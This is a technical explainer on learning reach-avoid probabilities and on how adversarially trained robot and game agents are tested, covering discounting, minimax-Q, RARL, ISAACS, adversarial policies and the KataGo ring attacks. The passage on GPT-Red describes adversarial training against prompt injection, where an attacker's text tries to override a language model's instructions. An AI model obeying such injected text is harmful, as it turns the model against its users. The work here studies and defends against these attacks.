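With noise, a higher average margin doesn't always mean a higher probability of success. Suppose a vehicle has two routes across a wet floor. On the first, it arrives with a margin of 0.1 in nine runs out of ten and hits a shelf with a margin of −2 in the tenth. On the second, it arrives with a margin of 1 in half the runs and stops just short of the dock, at −0.2, in the other half. The second route has the higher average margin (0.4 versus −0.11), even though its probability of success is lower (0.5 versus 0.9).

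The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Any function with the right sign is a valid margin, so the designers could also score the shelf collision as −0.5. This would change the first route's average from −0.11 to 0.04 but leave its probability of success at 0.9.

If the operator averages the next value before taking the minimum, its result is neither the probability of success nor the average margin. Suppose the current clearance is 0.5 and the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −0.2. Ignoring the discount, the operator gives min{0.5, 0.4} = 0.4, but the margins of the two possible runs are 0.5 and −0.2, which average 0.15. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) averages a minimum of margins over a policy's random actions during training, then switches to a deterministic policy. The paper acknowledges that its theory depends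 on a system without noise. An operator of similar form can bound a probability, but only if its terms are designed for that purpose.

The other option is to treat the noise as part of the disturbance. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails for unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise, and can be very conservative even for bounded noise. This approach also can't distinguish a state that fails under typical noise from one that fails only after an extremely unlucky sequence, because neither has a worst-case guarantee.

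A guarantee that holds only for bounded noise can still give a lower bound on the probability of success when the noise is unbounded. Suppose the agent can reach its goal within ten steps against any permitted opponent and any noise of up to three standard deviations. If the noise at each step is a single number drawn independently from a normal distribution, it stays within that limit for all ten steps with probability 0.9973¹⁰, or about 0.973. The agent's worst-case probability of success is therefore at least 0.973.

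A "no" answer doesn't give a comparable upper bound, because the agent might fail only if the noise is at the three-standard-deviation limit, in the same direction, ten times in a row. The probability of noise at least that extreme is about 2 in $10^{29}$.

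## How can an agent learn the reach-avoid probability from rewards?

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it first enters the target set and 0 at every other step, and the run ends on arrival or collision. Its return is then 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise, so its expected undiscounted return is the reach-avoid probability, whereas an average of margins is not a probability. In the earlier formula for the reach-avoid probability as an expected sum of products, the reward corresponds to $1_G$, and ending the run corresponds to the product.

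Collisions need no separate penalty because a crash already takes away whatever chance of success the agent still had. A robot that would otherwise have reached the goal with probability 0.9 loses 0.9, and one that was nearly certain to fail loses almost nothing.

Q-learning is a standard way to learn such a return without a model. The program keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $x$. After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, or towards the reward alone if the run has ended. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an estimate of 0.5, a safe arrival raises the estimate to 0.55 and a crash lowers it to 0.45. If the action leads to arrival 40% of the time, the estimate drifts towards 0.4. The program doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the next states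 it observes already occur with those probabilities.

### What discounting does to the probability

Most learning programs discount future rewards, which rules out the false solutions that can arise without a deadline. But with a discount factor $\gamma$, a success after $T$ steps counts for only $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95, always after 200 steps, has a value of about 0.127, because each success counts for about 0.134.

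We can read the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after each step, as Bozkurt (2024) notes in *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. So 0.127 is the reach-avoid probability for a different robot that breaks down with probability 0.01 at every step.

The best policy for that robot may not be the best for the real one. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.80, while a longer route takes 60 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortcut has a value of 0.65 and the longer route 0.52, so the agent learns the shortcut. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are 0.78 and 0.89, and the agent learns the safer route.

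The discounted value is still a lower bound on the probability, because $\gamma^T$ is never more than 1. With an opponent, the discounted value is at most $r^{\pi,\sigma}(x)$ for every pair of policies, so a policy's worst-case discounted value is at most its worst-case probability. If the exact discounted max-min value is 0.6, the policy that attains it succeeds with probability at least 0.6 against every permitted opponent.

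Discounting also changes the opponent's best strategy. Suppose a forklift driver can either block the aisle, which delays the vehicle by 100 steps without endangering it, or ram the vehicle, which causes a crash with probability 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, blocking cuts the vehicle's value to 37% of what it was and ramming only to 70%, so an opponent that minimises the discounted value will block. The bound of 0.37 is valid, but the vehicle would succeed in every test against this opponent, even though its true worst-case success rate is 70%.

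### A denser signal that still gives a bound

For a fixed policy and no opponent, the discounted value satisfies

$$v(x) = 1_G(x) + \gamma\, 1_C(x)\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(x')\big],$$

where $C$ again contains the states in neither the target nor the unsafe set. Pan and colleagues call any function that bounds a policy's reach-avoid probability from below a reach-avoid probability certificate, and the exact solution $v$ is one. If the true probability is above some threshold, a discount factor close enough to 1 will also bring $v$ up to that threshold.

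Learning $v$ is difficult because every reward is 0 until the agent first reaches the target, so earlier updates don't help it distinguish better actions from worse ones. The method of Pan and colleagues also minimises a running cost, so an agent that has never reached the target may learn to stay near the start.

They therefore replace the equation with an operator that resembles the margin operators, though with the signs reversed so that lower values are better:

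$$B[V](x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min\big\{g(x),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}\Big\}.$$

Here $g$ is $-M$ in the target set and positive elsewhere, and $h$ is $M$ in the unsafe set and $-M$ elsewhere, for some constant $M > 0$. Designers can make $g$ vary with the distance to the goal, for example, which gives the agent some information before its first success. The operator is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point $V$. Pan and colleagues proved that from any state $x$ where $V(x)$ is negative, the policy's reach-avoid probability is at least $-V(x)/M$.

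Comparing $V$ with $v$ shows why the bound holds when a bound on average margins would not. Let $W = -V/M$. In the target set, $W$ and $v$ are both 1. In the unsafe set, $W$ is −1 and $v$ is 0. Everywhere else, $W$ is the larger of $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(x')]$ and the negative number $-g(x)/M$. Suppose we start from $v$ and apply the rule for $W$ repeatedly. The −1 for collisions can only lower the values, and $-g(x)/M$ cannot raise any value above $v$, because $v$ is never negative. So $W$ is at most $v$, which is at most the true probability. Away from the target, this argument depends only on the sign of $g$ and not on its size.

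The −1 makes the bound looser. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sparse equation gives 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, while the new operator gives 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.792. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the new operator would give 0, which is a trivial lower bound.

The learning program instead applies the maximum and minimum to each sampled successor and then averages the results, which limits how much a crash can subtract. If $g$ is $0.2M$ in the state just described, the result is 0.871. The same comparison with $v$ shows that this is still a lower bound if the program finds the exact solution. A neural network finds only an approximate solution, so its output is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

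Long runs weaken the bound further, because discounting shrinks it as it shrinks $v$. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing $-V/M$ by a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful runs from the current state. With the sparse equation and an exact factor, this would give the true probability, because $v$ is the probability of success multiplied by that factor.

But the agent must learn the factor from its own successful runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the result too high. In the 200-step example, the correct factor is 0.134, which gives 0.127/0.134 = 0.95. If the network estimates 0.12 instead, the result is 1.06, which is impossible for a probability. Pan and colleagues say that the corrected number is not a certified bound, and they use it only to guide training.

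The RAPCPO algorithm uses the corrected estimate to divide the states into two groups. Where the estimate meets the required probability, training reduces cost while trying to keep success likely. Elsewhere, it aims only to make success more likely. When the updates for the two aims conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each.

Pan and colleagues compared the two operators on four simulated tasks, with the same amount of training and with the compensation factor in both cases:

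| Task | Noise on actions | Reach rate, sparse equation | Reach rate, new operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 10% Gaussian | 0.4387 | 0.7986 |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 10% Gaussian | 0.3218 | 0.9434 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | None | 0.4526 | 0.7821 |
| FixedWing (aircraft) | None | 0.4713 | 0.8764 |

The denser signal clearly helps, and the gain on Hopper is very large. But these success rates come from simulation, and the main experiments required a probability of only 0.5. Hopper easily exceeded that because the updates keep optimizing for success after the requirement is met. Raising the requirement from 0.7 to between 0.8 and 1 sharply increased Hopper's costs but raised its reach rate only slightly.

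None of the four tasks had an opponent, so the reach rates in the table don't measure how well these robots would do against one. The bound would still apply to a game, since it holds for each pair of policies separately.

### Using a deadline instead of a discount

With a deadline, the agent can learn without a discount factor. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* adds the remaining time to the state and freezes the system when it enters the target or the unsafe set. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the system is in the target when time runs out. Since a crashed system can't leave the unsafe set, the agent receives this reward exactly when the system reaches the target safely before the deadline. The paper proves that the undiscounted return equals the reach-avoid probability. In practice, the program can end the run and give the reward as soon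 as the system reaches the target.

This gives the right objective, but an ordinary learning algorithm may still estimate the probability poorly. For a system in continuous time with Brownian noise, the best achievable probability satisfies a known differential equation, which the paper uses to improve the estimate. Training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually adds a penalty for violating the equation or its boundary conditions. Computing this penalty requires the equations of motion and the size of the noise, so the method suits designers who have a model but can't solve the equation on a grid.

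The order of the two stages matters. The paper tested three methods on a problem with an exact solution, in which a point moves along a line and has to pass position 2 within two seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy with all ten random seeds but estimated the probability less accurately. Using the differential equation alone produced a good policy with only four seeds. With the other six, the network learned a nearly trivial function, because a constant function satisfies the equation (its derivatives are all zero) and the errors at the boundary were small. The combined method found a good policy with every seed and was as accurate as the four successful runs.

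The harder test was a simulated car that had to reach a controlled drift without spinning or leaving the road. The state has eight dimensions, including the remaining time. Rewards were again too rare when training runs started from all over the state space, because most runs ended before the car reached the drift. Early runs therefore started close to the drift, and later runs started from a wider range of states.

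The final network's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.0586 against simulated success rates, compared with 0.0657 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed starting horizon. This is about 11% lower but still corresponds to a typical error of about 24 percentage points. The combined method was more accurate mainly in states far from those the car usually visited, and slightly less accurate close to them. To tell whether a state's probability is 0.90 or 0.99, a designer would have to simulate the policy many times from that state.

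The noise in both tests was random, and neither had an opponent.

### Learning against an opponent

Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman proposed in 1994, extends Q-learning to zero-sum games. In a turn-based game, the program keeps an estimate for every action of both players and updates it after each move:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\Big[R(x) + \gamma(x)\cdot\begin{cases}\max_{a'} Q(x',a') & \text{if the agent moves in } x',\\ \min_{a'} Q(x',a') & \text{if the opponent moves in } x'.\end{cases}\Big]$$

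Here $a$ is the action of whichever player moves in $x$, and the discount factor may depend on the state. The only change from Q-learning is the minimum, which represents an opponent that makes its most damaging move at every later turn.

In the corridor game with a guard who sees the robot's choice, suppose the guard goes right 80% of the time during training. Ordinary Q-learning treats the guard's moves as part of the noise. It learns that going left succeeds with probability 0.76 and going right with probability 0.46, so it sends the robot left, which is the best reply to this particular guard. Minimax-Q, trained on the same runs, also records what the guard did. It learns all four entries of the table and takes the lower one in each row, which gives left a value of 0.2 and right a value of 0.4. It therefore learns the max-min policy, which is to go right.

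So the opponent in training doesn't have to play well. It only has to keep trying every action in every state, as the agent must. A real guard is unlikely to do this, so training usually takes place in a simulator where the program controls both players. The program must also be able to see which action the opponent took. If both players move at once, the program uses the value of the whole table, which is 0.55 in the corridor game, instead of the maximum or minimum over single actions. The agent may then have to randomise.

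With suitable learning rates and a discount factor below 1, minimax-Q converges to the exact discounted values in a finite game. But convergence does not bound the error after a finite number of steps, and the discounted values have all the defects described above.

### Rewards for tasks that never end

A reward on arrival works because a reach-avoid run ends. Many robot tasks never end, such as patrolling two rooms forever without entering a third. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to choose rewards and discounts for any task that a designer can write in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen eventually, always or repeatedly. One of the simplest of these is the reach-avoid task, in which the agent must stay out of the unsafe set until it reaches the target.

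The method first translates the task into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the robot's progress. The program adds the automaton's state to the robot's own and gives each combined state a number, called a colour. The translation ensures that a run completes the task exactly when the highest colour it visits infinitely often is odd.

If there are $\kappa$ colours, numbered from 0, a state with colour $c$ has the discount factor $1-\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Higher colours therefore have stronger discounts. The reward in that state is $\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}$ if $c$ is odd and 0 if $c$ is even.

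A reach-avoid task needs two colours, with 1 used once the robot has arrived safely and 0 used otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the robot receives a reward of 0.01 per step after arrival, discounted by 0.99 per step, for a total of 1. Before arrival, the discount factor is 0.9999, so the 200-step policy with a success probability of 0.95 has a value of 0.93. For this task, the scheme is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 on arrival with a discount factor of 0.9999.

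It is more useful for a robot that has to keep returning to a charger. If the charger has colour 1 and the robot visits it every ten steps forever, its value at the charger is 0.92 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.99 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the robot eventually stops returning, its value shrinks towards 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that for any fixed pair of deterministic policies that depend only on the combined state, the value approaches the probability of completing the task as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

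Maximising the worst-case return then maximises the worst-case probability if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A finite game has finitely many such policies, so any two different success probabilities differ by at least some fixed amount. With a small enough $\varepsilon$, the values are so close to the probabilities that a policy with a lower worst-case probability can't have a higher worst-case return. But the required $\varepsilon$ depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so the designers have to guess it.

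They can't choose a tiny number either, because with seven colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor for colour 0 is $1-10^{-14}$, which makes learning extremely slow. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore start with a single colour and add others only when needed. Each visit to a state with a higher colour has a small chance of switching the game to a version that includes that colour. The switch is therefore certain if the robot keeps returning to the state forever, but unlikely if it passes through only once or twice.

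### Robots with an adversary

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, tested an earlier version of these rewards with minimax-Q on a five-by-five grid. The robot had to keep visiting two kinds of cell forever and eventually stay inside one of two safe zones. In the first experiment, an adversary saw each move and could either push the robot towards one chosen side with probability 0.1 or make it slip sideways with probability 0.2, split evenly between the two sides. After 128,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the robot had learned to go back and forth between two cells further down the grid. It avoided the convenient cells in the top corners, where a push could take it out of the safe zone.

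In the second experiment, the adversary was another robot that tried to catch the first. Each robot slipped sideways with a total probability of 0.2. There were 625 combinations of positions, and training took 512,000 episodes. The first robot learned to stay in its zone unless the pursuer was in the same one, because crossing between the top and bottom of the grid carried at least a 0.2 probability of getting stuck permanently. It also learned to leave the crossing to the pursuer, which might get stuck instead. This behavior is sensible, but the evidence for it consists of the learned policies and value estimates. For tasks like these, with two alternative ways to succeed, the 2020 theory guarantees only a lower bound on what the agent can achieve, not the optimum.

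Bozkurt and colleagues used a much better test in their 2021 experiments. After training, they fixed the robot's policy and used the model checker PRISM to compute its worst-case probability of completing its task against every adversary in the model. The learner had no access to that model. The robot had to never enter a danger zone, and either settle at a charger or stay in a workspace while repeatedly visiting a charger and a monitored area. The adversary saw each move and could deflect it sideways with probability 0.2. The results were averaged over ten training runs on each of three maps.

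On the easiest map, adding colours gradually made little difference. On the second, it worked much better than starting with all five colours, which had not converged by 100 million steps. An earlier method by Hahn and colleagues had not converged after a billion steps, because the chance of a positive reward was about one in 100 million. On the third map, the robot had to move left in three particular cells to keep the adversary from eventually dragging it into the danger zone. The gradual version was again well ahead, while the version that started with all five colours was still improving slowly.

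All three maps are small enough for a model checker to solve directly if someone supplies the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know these probabilities needs 100 million steps, which is a lot for such a small map.

For a larger problem, Bozkurt and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks and trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to keep touching two targets without leaving a defined box or hitting a ball. Before each run, the adversary placed the ball in whichever of five random positions had the lowest estimated probability of success. The arm learned reasonable policies in about 700,000 steps and near-optimal ones in about 1.4 million.

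A run counted as a success if the arm touched both targets at least five times in the second half of its 200 steps without hitting the ball. That is a reasonable proxy for "forever", but the adversary was weak. It moved only once, choosing among five options using the arm's own value network. If the network overestimated the arm's chances with the ball in some position, the adversary would tend to avoid that position, and the test would miss the weakness.

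## How are training opponents produced, and what does success against them show?

In the robot-arm test, the adversary moved once and had five options, but an adversary that can push a walking robot at every step, with any force up to a limit, has infinitely many. Minimax-Q takes the minimum over a list of opponent actions, and infinitely many actions can't be listed. There are also too many states to store in a table. For large problems, researchers therefore usually replace the exact minimum with a second learner. One neural network chooses the agent's actions, another chooses the opponent's, and training rewards the second when the first does badly.

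### Alternating training

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots this way. Their method, RARL, trains the agent's network to raise the agent's expected return and the adversary's network to lower it by applying forces to chosen points, such as the hopping robot's foot.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program freezes the adversary's network, runs the simulator with both networks, and adjusts the agent's network to raise the return. After a set number of updates, it freezes the agent's network and adjusts the adversary's to lower the return. The designers limit how much force the adversary may apply. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and an adversary that always wins leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

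The best RARL agents earned clearly more reward than the best ordinarily trained agents on two of five tasks, and about the same on the other three, even without an adversary. The tasks rewarded moving forward or staying upright, so these results don't directly measure how safely an agent reaches a goal.

### Cycles and weak opponents

Alternating training may not converge. In the corridor game where both players choose at once, suppose each phase runs until the learner has found its best reply. If the robot starts by going left, the guard learns to go left, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.2. The robot then learns to go right, which raises its probability of success to 0.7, and the guard learns to follow, which lowers it to 0.4. The robot goes back to the left, which raises it to 0.9, and the cycle repeats when the guard learns to go left again.

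A developer who stops after one of the robot's phases will see a success rate of 0.7 or 0.9. The policy with the 0.9 success rate has the weaker guarantee, with a worst-case probability of 0.2 compared with 0.4 for the other policy.

One remedy is to let the opponent learn much faster than the agent. Suppose the robot changes its probability of going left in small steps, and the guard finds its best reply after each step. If the robot goes left more than 30% of the time, the guard goes left, and the robot gains by going left less. Below 30%, the guard goes right, and the robot gains by going left more. The robot therefore ends up close to the max-min policy.

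The theory is weaker for neural networks. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) proves that training converges if it starts close to a local equilibrium, the opponent learns fast enough relative to the agent, and the value network learns slowly. At such an equilibrium, no small change to the opponent's network makes the opponent more damaging, but a large change might.

The opponent can also stop improving, leaving the agent to overfit to it. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains walking humanoid robots, calls this the weak adversary dilemma. The paper gives the attacker its own reward for making the robot fail, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This may well produce a better attacker, but the equilibrium of the new game might not be the max-min solution of the original.

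### ISAACS

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, combined a faster opponent with the margin functions used in Hamilton–Jacobi methods. ISAACS covers avoidance only, with no target to reach and a bounded disturbance instead of noise. It trains three networks. The first, the critic, estimates the discounted safety margin $Q(x,a,d)$ that follows from a state and both players' actions. Training moves this estimate towards

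$$(1-\gamma)\,c(x') + \gamma \min\{c(x'),\, Q(x',a',d')\},$$

where $c$ is the safety margin, $x'$ is the next state, and $a'$ and $d'$ are the actions the two players' networks would choose there. The agent's network learns to choose actions that raise $Q$, and the opponent's network learns to choose ones that lower it. Both also receive a bonus for randomness, which shrinks over time. The program updates the critic and the opponent several times for each update of the agent.

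It also keeps a leaderboard of past agents and opponents. Before each run, it draws an opponent from the leaderboard, favoring those that have won most often, so that the agent doesn't adapt to a single opponent.

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car that had to stay on a straight road and avoid obstacles. The car's state has five dimensions, which is just small enough to solve the problem on a grid of about 91 million points, so they could compare the trained opponent with the exact solution's opponent. The learned driving policy failed to stay safe from 10.4% of the states that were truly safe. The trained opponent also missed some of the policy's weaknesses, since 12% of the states where the policy failed against the exact opponent looked safe against the trained one.

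The true share of missed failures could be higher, because the exact opponent is optimal against an agent that also plays optimally. It doesn't target this agent's particular mistakes, as a best response would. Another weak point is that both players learn from the same critic. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, the opponent has no reason to steer toward it.

### Self-play and populations

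In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its own earlier versions. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) credits this method with surpassing human performance in chess, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. When the two sides have different jobs, like the robot and the guard, each has its own network and trains against current or earlier versions of the other.

Training against older opponents makes it harder for an agent to forget a defence it once knew. A theorem also supports this practice in small zero-sum games. If each player repeatedly chooses its best reply to the mix of all the other's past choices, a process called fictitious play, the frequencies of their choices approach a max-min solution. In the corridor game, the robot's overall share of left turns approaches 30%.

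The guarantee applies to the mix, though, not to the last policy trained. Suppose the pool contains one guard who always goes left and one who always goes right, in equal shares. The robot then succeeds 55% of the time in either corridor, so always going left looks as good as any other policy, even though its worst-case probability of success is 20%. A success rate against a pool is an average-case probability, with the pool as the distribution over opponents.

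Variety in the pool of training opponents still helps in practice. The net-carrying drones described earlier caught a strong evader far more often after training against a varied pool than after training against a single scripted opponent.

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, sees it and replies. The agent leads in MAGICS and ISAACS, which is the cautious arrangement. In *Convex-Concave Zero-sum Markov Stackelberg Games*, the opponent moves first at each step, and the agent picks its reply from the actions that keep it safe. This order matches the version of the corridor game worth 0.70 to the robot, rather than the one worth 0.40.

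The paper's nested training method improves the agent several times for each update of the opponent. It converges to an equilibrium in polynomial time, but only under restrictive conditions, including linear or nearly linear policies and motion. The proof also works best for a reward based on distance to the goal. For a reward that measures the discounted probability of arrival, it assumes an oracle that can solve the agent's half of the problem.

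The experiment went beyond these conditions, with neural networks and cars that have to steer. One car had to reach a goal within 50 steps while the other, which started between it and the goal, tried to get within a small capture radius. The paper compares two agents, one trained in the Stackelberg game and one in a game where both cars move at once:

| Opponent | Success of Stackelberg agent | Success of simultaneous-move agent |
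|---|---|---|
| Trained in the Stackelberg game | 98% | 19% |
| Trained in the simultaneous-move game | 84% | 61% |
| Trained only to chase | 100% | 0% |
| Hand-written chaser | 62% | 0% |

The first three rows are averages over sets of 50 matches, and the last is from 100 runs. The Stackelberg agent did better against every opponent. Part of its advantage may come from the rule that removed unsafe actions from its choices. That rule also kept training runs going that would otherwise have ended in a crash.

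The agent succeeded 98% of the time against the opponent it had trained with, and 62% of the time against a hand-written rule that takes whichever step brings it closest to the agent. It collided in the rest of those runs. The network that had trained only to chase never won a match, although it had the same job as the hand-written rule.

### What a success rate against a trained opponent proves

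Let $\hat\sigma$ be a trained opponent and $\Sigma$ the set of permitted opponent policies, with $\hat\sigma$ among them. Then

$$\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} r^{\pi,\sigma}(x) \;\le\; r^{\pi,\hat\sigma}(x),$$

because a minimum can't exceed any one of its members. The agent's true success rate against a trained opponent is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case probability. The 62% above tells us that the car's worst-case probability is probably not much more than 62%, allowing for chance in 100 runs. It could be zero.

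If a trained opponent beats the agent, the agent has a real weakness, at least in the simulator, but winning every time against that opponent doesn't prove any lower bound on the agent's probability of success against others.

The opponent from training is also a poor choice for the test, since the agent has learned to beat it. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, controllers had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there while an opponent pushed on it. Their controller won 78.8% of games against its own training opponent but only 67.4% against the opponent from a simpler version of the method, even though the run that produced that second opponent also produced a much worse controller.

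### Training fresh opponents

A stronger test starts by holding the agent's policy fixed. The agent is then part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary one-player problem. An exact solution is the attacker's best response, which model checkers can find in small finite games. In larger games, the tester has to train an attacker, rewarding it for every run in which the agent crashes or fails to arrive in time.

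Training may get stuck on a weak attacker, so a careful tester trains several from different random starting points, preferably with different algorithms, and keeps the most damaging. The tester should then measure that attacker again on new runs, because picking the lowest of several results tends to understate the agent's success rate. For example, if the agent succeeds 90% of the time against each of ten attackers and the tester runs each attacker 100 times, the lowest of the ten results will be about 85% on average, just by chance.

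Pinto and colleagues used a version of this test in 2017. They froze their agents, trained new adversaries against them, and found that RARL agents kept more of their reward than ordinary ones. But they acknowledge that the new adversaries were similar to those used in training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes some alternatives. ISMCTS-BR learns a best response using a tree search that takes a lot of compute. MADRID needs no training and searches for situations in which the agent plays badly.

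### Agents that lose to opponents who can barely play

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play over at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner succeeded 53% of the time against a normal blocker and 14% of the time against an attacker trained for 20 million steps.

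The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so odd behavior alone doesn't explain the attacker's wins. When Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the attacker had been winning mainly through what the runner saw, rather than by blocking its path. But with its opponent's position hidden, the runner lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker.

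Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it. But repeating the procedure produced a new attacker that beat the retrained runner, this time by physically obstructing it.

Researchers had a better chance to test defences in Go, because its best programs are far stronger than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues found that KataGo, a leading open-source program, misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Their attacker, otherwise a weak player, won 97% of its games against KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

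KataGo's developer had tried to defend it by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The new version resisted the original attacker, but new attackers beat it. One of them used a quite different strategy and won 91% of games against KataGo, which was searching enough to play at a superhuman level. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The developer then added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

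The second defence was an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender could beat every attacker it had met. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker from an early version of the original one, without access to the intermediate defenders. With less than 5% of the defender's training compute, the new attacker learned another version of the ring attack and won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender used a moderate amount of search.

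The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, but ring attacks still beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an agent that only plays copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

The three defences helped, but none came close to removing the weakness. The final defender from the arms race was much harder to beat when it searched more, and its last attacker won only 42% of games at the highest search setting.

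### When the search finds nothing

If every new attacker fails, the agent may be robust, or the attackers may have been bad at searching for ways to beat it. We can't tell which from the success rates alone.

Suppose a guard can make a robot crash only by turning left or right in one exact sequence of twenty moves, and gets no reward for a partly correct sequence. The robot's worst-case probability of reaching its goal safely is zero. But a guard that explores at random finds the sequence only about once in a million runs, so a test of 100,000 runs will record no crashes with probability 0.91.

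In the Go arms race, three of the nine defenders seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, but those attackers had got stuck in training. The final attacker later beat all nine defenders, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three were no more robust than the rest.

In a sumo game, Gleave and colleagues' specially trained attackers were also not best responses against two of the three wrestlers. They won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents had won, whereas a best response does at least as well as any other opponent. Every tester can easily check for this, because if a scripted or ordinary opponent does more damage than the trained one, the search for a best response has failed.

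A failed search is better evidence of robustness when it uses more attackers, more training and more varied starting points. But even with thousands of attackers, the lowest success rate observed isn't a lower bound on the success rate against all possible attackers.

### The picture in 2026, and how much of it applies to robots

*GPT-Red* (2026) trained language models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to override the model's instructions. Models improved fastest when the attackers they trained against also kept learning, and they ended up more robust to attacks held out from training than models trained against frozen attackers. Adversarial training therefore works, at least against the attacks tested.

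*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play agents remain brittle when an adversary removes some of their available actions, in small poker games and other settings. A targeted adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. However, their original opponents could not remove actions, so there was no particular reason to expect robustness to this attack, and the result partly reflects the choice of $\Sigma$.

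Results from poker, Go and language models apply only partly to a vehicle trying to reach a loading dock. The inequality carries over exactly, since any game that ends in a win or a loss is a reach-avoid problem with the won positions as the target set and the lost ones as the unsafe set. But the size of the gap doesn't carry over, because a Go attacker can choose among hundreds of moves, while a disturbance might only be able to push a car slightly off course. Gleave and colleagues found that four-legged robots, whose bodies have fewer moving parts, were much less vulnerable than humanoids.

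Most people a robot meets won't have practised against a copy of it for 20 million steps, which is a good reason to expect fewer such failures on average in ordinary use. This reasoning is weaker when someone wants the robot to fail, because people can copy an attack once a computer has found it. For example, a human expert has beaten the Go program KataGo by imitating the trained attackers.

The runner and blocker game is the closest of these to a reach-avoid task, since the runner has a line to reach, but the runner may touch the blocker freely. With the same two policies, a rule against collisions could only lower the runner's 14% success rate, because it would turn some successes into failures and never the reverse.

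## How much experience does a guarantee need when the transition probabilities are unknown?

In a small game, experience can provide a lower bound on an agent's worst-case probability of success if the learner allows for the error in its estimates. Tests against trained opponents can't prove such a bound. The amount of experience needed for the bound depends on what the designers already know.

The usual form of guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The designers choose two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

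$$\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} r^{\hat\pi,\sigma}(x) \;\ge\; V(x) - \varepsilon,$$

where $V(x)$ is the max-min value. It must do so after $m$ samples, where $m$ depends only on the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

In the corridor game where both players choose at once, the max-min value is 0.55. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, at least 99% of training attempts would return a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.50 against any guard. The remaining 1% allows for unlucky training data and is not the robot's chance of crashing.

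### Why a rare transition defeats every algorithm

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that no algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for reaching a target with no deadline, even without an opponent. Their argument uses two models that differ only in a rare transition.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a red hatch and a blue hatch, both stuck. Each push opens the hatch with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. In the first model, the red hatch leads to the goal and the blue one to a shaft with no way out. In the second model, the destinations are swapped. A robot that keeps pushing the correct hatch reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that keeps pushing the other hatch never reaches it.

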